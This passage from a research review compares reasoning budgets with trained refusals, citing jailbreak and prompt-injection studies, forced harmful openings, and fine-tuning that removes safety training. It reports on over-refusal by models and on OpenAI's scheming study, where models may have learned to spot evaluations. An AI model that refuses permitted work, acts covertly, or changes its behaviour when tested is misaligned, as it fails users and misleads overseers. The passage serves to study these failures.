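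This intervention is good evidence that those heads help cause the harmful answers. It is weaker evidence that disabling them improves the models' judgment, because the test included no harmless requests, and the models may have started refusing those too. Collapsed output would also count as harmless. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling many heads can cause such a collapse, so they disabled no more than 3% of them when they measured answers.

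The probe also may not measure an intention to refuse. Every refused example in its training data was harmful and every answered one was ordinary, so a probe that detected only harm would have done just as well. If this probe detects harm, the long plateau shows that the model represents the harm throughout its reasoning, and the cliff marks the point where its activations start to reflect what it is about to do. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in chat models, which represent harm at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply. The reasoning models would then recognize harm but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal.

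Either reading counts against depletion. If refusing used up a resource, the refusal score should fall gradually over the reasoning trace, but it holds steady and then drops within a few tokens of standard formatting. When Yin and colleagues cut the DeepSeek models' reasoning short and made them answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often, whereas effortful control predicts that they would refuse less often with less reasoning.

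### Thinking budget as time pressure

Psychologists put people under time pressure by setting a deadline. For a reasoning model, the equivalent of a deadline is a thinking budget, which limits how much it can write before it has to answer.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the reasoning budget of two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They ran many kinds of attack without training the models to resist any of them. When the rule was clear, more reasoning usually helped the models resist. In one test, the models had to answer a question from a web page where an attacker had planted instructions to write a different word. In most settings, the attack success rate fell to zero as reasoning increased.

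The results for harmful requests were mixed. The models' answers to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks became safer almost steadily as reasoning increased. But when another model could keep rewriting a harmful request, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to rewrites that removed the harmful purpose, so that an informative answer might no longer break OpenAI's policy. That is a fair objection to the scoring, but it also means that extra reasoning helped least when the rule was unclear, which is when a model would most need to deliberate.

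Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the next three and 22.6 at the highest. The team then tried each successful attack on the other levels, and these attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Part of the difference between those two rates may come from the choice of attacks, because the ones tried at the lowest level had already worked against more reasoning, while the ones tried at the highest had only worked against less.

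An attacker can also put a model under something like time pressure. Zaremba and colleagues found an input that made the models reason less, and other attacks then worked better, especially on o1-mini.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled how many tokens they used for reasoning. They cut off reasoning that reached the limit and asked for the answer, and they prompted models that stopped early to continue. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased how often QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions from about 35% to about 75%. The prompt had explicitly told the model to ignore them, so it had a clear rule to apply.

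Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens. This looks like the efficiency of an automatic process. But if the first sentence of a trace often settles the outcome, 100 tokens are enough to include it, and the experiment never applied real time pressure. The same caveat applies to the experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, in which added text shortened reasoning traces, because a trace could lose most of its length and keep its opening.

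When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning traces instead of the answers, measured refusal of harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning budget rose. Some of this drop follows from length alone. If each token has a small independent chance p of introducing harmful content, the chance of at least one instance in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p at one in 10,000, that chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In many cases the models evidently wrote harmful material in the trace and then refused, so an answer doesn't simply continue all the text before it.

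More reasoning also seems to help only if the model can still interpret its input. Zaremba and colleagues found that an o1 model misclassified 46% of a set of subtly altered images, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning they tried. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three image-reading models that had received different amounts of training to resist such alterations. They told each model to ignore text planted in an image while an attacker adjusted the image to force a particular reply. The instruction made the model with the most of this training much harder to attack, made little lasting difference to the middle one and didn't protect the one with the least. These attacks forced wrong answers rather than answers to harmful requests, but they illustrate why a comprehension check matters, since a model that misreads a request won't refuse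 it more reliably by reasoning about the misreading for longer.

Switching reasoning off is a stronger form of time pressure. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful. People likewise mostly kept their first answers to moral dilemmas when Bago and De Neys gave them time to reconsider.

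When turning reasoning on changed the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. In signal detection terms, reasoning mainly shifted the threshold for refusing, and the direction of the shift depended on the model. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning supplies the control behind refusals. It fits better with the idea that reasoning amplifies whatever tendency training gave the reasoning trace.

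The evidence on newer commercial models is less direct. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that the reasoning of four current models stayed largely safe on most prompts. When the reasoning turned harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too, with little sign of recovery. The request may have caused both, so this doesn't show that the reasoning made the answer harmful.

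Halimeh and colleagues varied reasoning in 2026 models, but they studied shopping choices, not refusals. Extra reasoning protected against preselected defaults mostly in the larger models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and increased susceptibility to social cues mostly in the smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. If the effect of reasoning on refusals also varies with model size, a result from an open model with 8 billion parameters may not predict what more reasoning does in a leading one.

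### Arguments in the trace and prompts to reflect

Changing the arguments in a reasoning trace tests the trace's influence more directly than changing its length. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning and had the model continue from there. An argument that a harmless request was harmful turned all 7 compliant answers into refusals. An argument that a prohibited request was innocent turned 6 out of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 out of 10 in a repeat of the test.

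These numbers are tiny, but they show that GPT-OSS-20B's decision isn't always final when the trace begins, because no argument could have changed an outcome that was fixed at the end of the prompt. The measurements inside the model add little evidence. As the argument got stronger, the model's activations shifted towards compliance along the refusal direction, but they shifted at least as much along about one in five random directions.

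Because the experimenter wrote the arguments, the result doesn't show how often the model would talk itself into or out of a refusal. It also doesn't show that the model weighed the arguments, since a trace that already argues for one side makes an answer on that side the natural continuation. A control could give the model equally long arguments for the same conclusion, some sound and some plainly bad. If only the sound ones worked, the model would be responding to reasons. If both worked equally well, the conclusion alone would be the cue.

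Asking a model to reflect is a gentler intervention, because the model writes its own reasoning. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Think Before Refusal* on five chat models from 2023 and 2024 that don't reason by default. When prompted to think about the request first, Llama-2-7B complied with 94% of harmless requests that sound harmful. When prompted to answer directly, it complied with 86% according to the paper's text, or 84% according to its results table. The reflection prompt raised Gemma 7B's compliance with such requests from 52% to 68%. Compliance with truly harmful requests stayed at 2% or less in every model.

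This is a gain in discrimination rather than a shift in the threshold. It suggests that these older models had a hasty first response to alarming words, which a little reasoning could correct. That is the opposite of what we would expect if compliance were the default and refusing took effort. However, the comparison prompt told the models to respond directly, which may itself have encouraged hasty refusals.

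A prompt to reason doesn't reliably have this effect. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that a generic cue to think step by step had only small and inconsistent effects on false refusals in models from four families. The models' training data mattered much more.

Reminders about safety can increase over-refusal. Ri and colleagues tested SafeRemind, a method that inserts safety phrases into the trace where the model seems about to commit to a response. The table gives their results, with d′ calculated from the two refusal rates.

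| Model | Harmful requests refused, without and with reminders | Harmless requests refused, without and with reminders | d′, without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1%, 19.2% | 6.0%, 11.0% | 0.43, 0.36 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4%, 67.5% | 21.2%, 44.9% | 0.26, 0.58 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7%, 66.7% | 38.5%, 70.4% | 0.36, −0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5%, 78.7% | 44.9%, 49.2% | 0.76, 0.82 |

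All four models are poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones here, partly because the team chose difficult requests. The reminders made every model refuse more of both kinds. Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, which is about right for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Olmo-3-7B-Think, however, also became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and Phi-4-Reasoning became so much worse that it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

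The reminders also made models switch less often between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, with a 78% drop in Phi-4-Reasoning. The extra text about safety therefore made the trace look more careful, but the trace contained less of the back-and-forth that deliberation would involve. Si and colleagues prompted models to consider what the request meant, whereas the reminders favoured one answer. This may be why only the prompt reduced false refusals so consistently.

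### Why visible reasoning need not be effort

A trace that discusses harm at length may be a learned script. The small DeepSeek models learnt to imitate another model's reasoning one token at a time, which doesn't require deliberating. GPT-OSS-20B's responses to blatant requests may also be scripted. In examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, it writes a few sentences saying that a policy disallows the request and that it must refuse. Its training rewarded it for recalling policy in this way, so it might produce those sentences whether or not the refusal depended on them.

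The trace may also justify an answer that the network had already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and calls the answer pre-committed. One sign of it is that the model gives the same answer when researchers remove the trace. By that standard, most of the outcomes that Ri and colleagues measured could be post-hoc. But this test shows only that the model didn't need the trace. A model that refuses with or without a trace may still use the trace when it has one.

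Even a reasoning trace that determines the answer need not involve effort in the psychologist's sense. Its length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a transformer spends about as much computation on an easy token as on a hard one. If refusals depended on effort, limiting the reasoning should weaken them, but it has not. The open models that Wu and colleagues tested refused harmful requests about as often when their reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and the small DeepSeek models refused such requests more often when Yin and colleagues stopped them from reasoning.

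## Training experiments on practising refusals or teaching the reasons for them

Developers can change refusals by having a model practise refusing in more situations or by training it on the reasons for refusing. Wider practice should help most if refusals are habits, whereas a model that deliberates about whether to refuse should benefit more from better reasons and more thinking before it answers.

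Comparing training on refusals with training on reasons doesn't cleanly separate habit from effortful control, because all fine-tuning works by repetition, and a model trained on reasons may only learn to recite them. The two accounts' predictions differ more clearly for requests that training didn't cover. If refusal is a habit, it should spread to any request that shares the trained cue, including harmless ones, and fail when a harmful request is disguised to hide that cue. The most useful results therefore come from tests on unfamiliar attacks and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

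### Recovering from a harmful start

After finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, Qi and colleagues tried to make it affect later words too. Ordinary refusal training raises the probability of a refusal given a request. They also trained the model on replies that begin as a harmful answer and switch to a refusal after k tokens, which raises the probability of a refusal given both the request and those k tokens. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

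They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with the model's own earlier answers to harmless instructions to keep the rest of its behavior the same.

| Kind of pressure | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply forced to open with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply forced to open with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised meaningless string, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
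| Optimised meaningless string, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model had practised with forced openings, and these attacks almost stopped working. It had not practised with the optimised strings, and their success rate only halved on one set of requests. This is roughly what we would expect from practice. Attacks that altered the sampling settings lost most of their success, although the model hadn't practised under those settings either. But they work by moving a reply away from its usual opening, which puts the model in much the same position as a forced opening does.

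Helpfulness fell slightly. The model's answers beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. This comparison used ordinary instructions, so it didn't test whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Further training can undo refusals quickly. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Recovery training helped refusals survive later fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove them. If these refusals were habits, they were very easy to overwrite, though editing a network's weights has no close counterpart in rats or people.

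*Any-Depth Alignment* measured a harm signal already present in the model partway through an answer, so recovery training may not need to teach the model to recognize harm at that point. The training might mainly connect that signal to a refusal at an unusual point in the reply, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

Consistency training gives a model practice in refusing disguised harmful requests. A model may refuse a plain request for help with a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests in several ways and kept the pairs in which a model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then fine-tuned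 the model to respond to the disguised request with its own refusal of the plain one.

A second version trains the model's activations instead of its words. It minimises the squared distance between the activations on the disguised and plain prompts, ‖h(disguised) − h(plain)‖², averaged over all layers and the final tokens that the two prompts share.

Irpan and colleagues tested training on words and training on activations on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. Training on words cut attack success on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on words and 38.1% after training on activations. But the model trained on words answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the model trained on activations answered 88.3%. The size of that gap is uncertain because the test set had fewer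 than 200 harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues also left out the usual training examples of such requests, and they expect adding them to reduce over-refusal.

The attack tests mixed disguises from training with new ones, so these averages don't show how well the practice generalises.

In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, training Gemma 3 4B on words made its replies to the two versions of a prompt more alike, while its activations moved further apart. So a model can learn to respond to two prompts in the same way without representing them similarly, as we would expect if training had attached one routine to more cues. We can only guess whether this also happens with refusals.

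Consistency training also teaches a model to ignore context, but context should sometimes change its answer. A request for the fraudulent bank email for an agreed security drill has the same form as a harmful request with a cover story. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. A devaluation test before and after consistency training would show whether the training makes refusals less sensitive to good reasons.

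### Reasons without the stock refusal

*Refuse without Refusal* compares training on stock refusals with training on reasons for refusing. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, in which the replies contained only a stock refusal, only a reason, or both. The table shows how often each model then refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Replies that mixed help with a refusal or warning count as refusals.

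| Model | Stock refusal only | Stock refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 48% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 53% | 29% |

No version complied with more than 6% of the plain harmful requests on either of two benchmarks. On jailbreaks, the models trained only on reasons gave harmful answers 13% to 20% of the time, about one percentage point less often than those trained on both the reasons and the stock phrase. Training on the stock phrase therefore increased over-refusal without measurably improving protection.

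In three of the models, this reflected better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. Averaged over the two sets of plain harmful requests, d′ was about 1.8 in Llama after training on both parts and 2.1 after training on reasons alone. The same comparison gave 2.0 and 2.6 in Gemma, and 2.0 and 2.4 in Qwen. In Mistral, d′ was lower after training on reasons alone (about 2.4, compared with 2.6), so the main change there was a more permissive threshold. These figures are rough because the models complied with so few harmful requests that a handful of answers can shift d′ noticeably.

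Llama trained on one-sentence reasons, about as long as the stock refusals, over-refused no more than Llama trained on full reasons, so the length of the replies doesn't explain the result. Giving the model more room to think doesn't make up for the difference in training either. With a generic prompt to think step by step, Llama still refused 53% of harmless lookalikes after training on stock refusals, compared with 32% after training on reasons.

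The same paper contains the best evidence that training can tie refusal to a cue. The researchers took the version trained only on reasons and added a stock refusal to the roughly 51 examples whose request contained a chosen word, such as "steal". They did this separately for five words and tested each model on harmless questions containing one of the five. In Mistral, compliance fell by an average of 20 percentage points on questions with the targeted word and by 5 points on questions with the other four.

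A second experiment replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!" and left the reasons unchanged. Llama then refused 55% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 60% with the stock refusal and 35% with reasons alone. The problem therefore seems to come more from repeating the same opening than from what the opening says. Llama improved somewhat when the training used 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, but it improved more when the phrases were removed.

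More practice at refusing increased over-refusal. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the Llama version trained only on stock refusals went from refusing 54% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones to refusing 82%, while the version trained on reasons stayed at about 35%. In the other three models, more examples of reasons also increased over-refusal, by 9 to 15 percentage points. Repetition strengthened an unwanted response, as a habit account would predict, although people in laboratory studies did not reliably form habits just by repeating an action more often.

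Calling the result of these experiments a habit is still an analogy, because the researchers changed which words accompanied a refusal, not whether refusing still served its purpose. They also didn't show that models trained on reasons deliberate. Reasons vary from request to request, so cues may simply have less repeated wording to become associated with. Reasons that named the requested action led to fewer false refusals than generic ones (25% against 37% in Llama), which suggests that their content matters. But generic reasons are also more repetitive, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of content from that of repetition.

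### Teaching a policy and how to apply it

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a policy before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method for the company's o-series reasoning models, and Melody Guan and colleagues describe it in a paper from the same year.

The training starts by giving a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy. The model writes a trace that discusses the policy, then an answer. A judge model that also has the policy scores these examples, and the developers keep the high-scoring ones. They then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the trace c and answer y from the request x alone, minimising −log p(c, y | x). Because the trace discusses rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn the rules to predict it.

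In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the judge scores new answers against the policy, and these scores serve as the reward, as BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains. For the bank email, a successful trace would show the model recalling the rule on fraud, noting that the email impersonates a bank, and refusing. If the user asked how to recognize such emails, the same rule should lead to an answer.

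According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, OpenAI's tests found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at rejecting harmful requests while allowing appropriate ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching reasons, because the models differed in size, data and general ability, and o1 also wrote a reasoning trace. A better test would give two copies of one model the same requests and the same amount of reasoning, but include the policy's explanations in only one copy's training.

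The Decoder also describes the reinforcement step as helping models "truly understand and internalize" the rules, which is an analogy with human learning. A model could earn the same reward by learning which policy sentence usually goes with which kind of request. The stock policy sentences in GPT-OSS-20B's traces are consistent with this.

OpenAI later applied the method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training on a general policy against scheming reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests were diverse, so this is decent evidence that a written policy can influence behaviour across many situations. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising evaluations.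 A model that behaved well because it recognised a test would be responding to a cue, not to the reasons in the policy. The tests also measured covert actions rather than refusals.

Later methods from other researchers, such as SaRO (2025), also train models to reason about safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the remaining unsafe behavior to the base model and tries to reduce it when the model answers, without retraining. If the base model is the source, teaching a model a policy leaves its older tendency to comply in place, much as ordinary refusal training does.

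### Combining fixed responses with closer scrutiny

A system can also use a fixed refusal for obvious cases and save closer scrutiny for the rest. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, built such a system around a small classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate the probabilities that a request is harmful or safe. If the two probabilities differ by more than a set margin, the system treats the case as clear. It answers all clearly harmful requests with the same stock refusal.

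Requests that seem clearly safe go to a "twin", a copy of the model trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery method. For doubtful requests, the system compares the original model's and the twin's probabilities for each next token. If they differ too much, the token comes from the twin. Otherwise, the system blends the probabilities as (1 − λ)p + λp′, where p comes from the original, p′ from the twin, and λ sets the twin's influence. This step, which Fang and colleagues call thinking, produces no reasoning trace and involves no weighing of reasons, so it isn't deliberation in the sense that matters here.

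They tested parts of the system separately on Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version | Reply forced to open with 20 harmful tokens | Obfuscated wording | Stories within stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Twin answers everything | 0.6% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Token comparison for everything | 7.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Full system with sorting | 5.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

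The twin does best against forced openings, which its training covered, and less well against disguises, so practice again works best on what the model practised. The sorting step adds little protection, since applying the token comparison to every request works almost as well. It more likely saves time, because most requests skip the slower comparison.

It is unclear how the system affects harmless requests that sound harmful. The full system left Llama's mathematics score almost unchanged and lowered its conversation score from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10, but neither test included requests chosen to sound harmful. Over-refusal is most likely when the system gives its stock refusal, because no later step can correct the classifier once it is confident that a request is harmful. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error can't be corrected either, because an attack that the classifier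 confidently judges harmless never reaches the token comparison.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to assess each turn of a conversation before responding. The model first writes what the user seems to intend and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. In one version of the training, the reward depends on whether the final decision matches the known type of conversation, harmful or harmless, and on whether a reply follows. A simple rule can check this, so the training needs no judge model.

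| Model | Version | Safe replies in harmful conversations | Harmless lookalikes refused (two benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0%, 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted to assess and decide | 66.3% | 8.0%, 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted and trained | 90.4% | 20.4%, 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2%, 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted to assess and decide | 71.8% | 14.8%, 37.9% |
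| Qwen3-8B | Prompted and trained | 93.4% | 26.4%, 56.8% |

The gains held up on benchmarks whose attacks were not in the training data. In conversations with attacks written by people, safe replies rose from 38.0% to 58.5% in Llama and from 22.3% to 75.2% in Qwen. But the trained models also refused far more harmless requests. Calculations using the stricter of the two benchmarks suggest that Qwen became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.3) and much more inclined to refuse (c fell from 0.55 to −0.84). These figures are only approximate, because the harmful requests came in conversations and the harmless ones came alone.

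Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the format in Llama. Removing the decision line reduced safety on every benchmark and left the model less safe than the original against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but increased over-refusal. Writing about the user's intent therefore gave little protection unless the model also stated a decision, but it helped the model decide more accurately which requests to refuse.

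The researchers also replaced the model's decision with one of their own. When they inserted "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they inserted "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still gave safe replies far more often. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision before it.

This division resembles the third account of refusal, in which recognising harm is separate from deciding what to do. But the researchers imposed the format, so the experiment shows that such a division can work, not that ordinary models refuse this way.

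### Whether less sycophancy strengthens refusal

If models comply with harmful requests because they have a general tendency to please users, reducing that tendency should strengthen refusals without any practice at refusing. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models. Sycophancy here means excessive flattery or agreement.

They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to find the feature that best separated sycophantic answers from independent ones. They then fine-tuned the models on sycophantic answers, which would normally make them more sycophantic. In some runs they added the feature to the activations throughout training, because the weights should then change less to produce it. After training they stopped adding it and tested the models.

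In the largest model, this lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised refusals of plain harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. Adding random features sometimes raised refusals just as much. Refusing a plain harmful request therefore doesn't seem to depend much on resisting a general pull towards pleasing the user. This counts against one version of effortful control, in which models are drawn to please the user by default and must overcome that pull to refuse.

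The results differed when the user applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a push to comply to the same 296 requests, along with praise or expressions of trust, dependence or disappointment.

| Model | Change in refusals under pressure after sycophantic fine-tuning (points) | Gain from adding the feature during training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| 35B-A3B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

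Adding the feature recovered about 95% of the loss in the largest model. This fits the idea that deference contributes to a model's first concession when a user objects. However, the researchers selected these versions from many training runs, and they describe some of the recipes as exploratory. They also measured how much refusal a model kept while learning to be sycophantic, which is different from making a normal assistant less sycophantic.

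### Rules, judgment and the cost of each

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi compares OpenAI's deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise answers, and the developers train on the results. The principles shape the training data, but the model doesn't need to recall them when it answers. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of its principles and trains it to consult that text from memory.

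Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines that combine fixed rules with judgment. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly favours judgment and explains the reasons behind its guidance. It also sets a few hard constraints, including one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should keep to these even when an argument for crossing them seems compelling. OpenAI's Model Spec sets limits that users can't lift and leaves room for judgment within them. These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, so they aren't evidence of how a model reaches a refusal.

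There is a good case for making some refusals insensitive to argument. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with deliberative alignment, stopped refusing several requests when Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into its reasoning. Attackers usually can't write in a model's reasoning trace, but the result illustrates the risk that a model that can be persuaded by good reasons can also be persuaded by false ones. No one has tested whether models trained on reasons are easier to argue out of refusing than models trained on stock phrases.

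A simple calculation suggests where a fixed rule is worth its cost. Suppose a share q of the requests in some category are legitimate, and refusing one of them does harm b. A model that uses judgment wrongly refuses a share f of the legitimate requests and wrongly answers a share e of the others, each of which does harm h. Always refusing costs qb per request, while judging costs qfb + (1 − q)eh. Always refusing is better if

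(1 − q)eh > q(1 − f)b.

Suppose 99% of requests are legitimate, and the model wrongly refuses 10% of those and wrongly answers 5% of the rest. The fixed rule is then better only if a harmful answer is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. These numbers are invented, but a ratio that high is plausible for questions about weapons that could kill thousands of people, and much less plausible for a shop owner's question about shoplifting.
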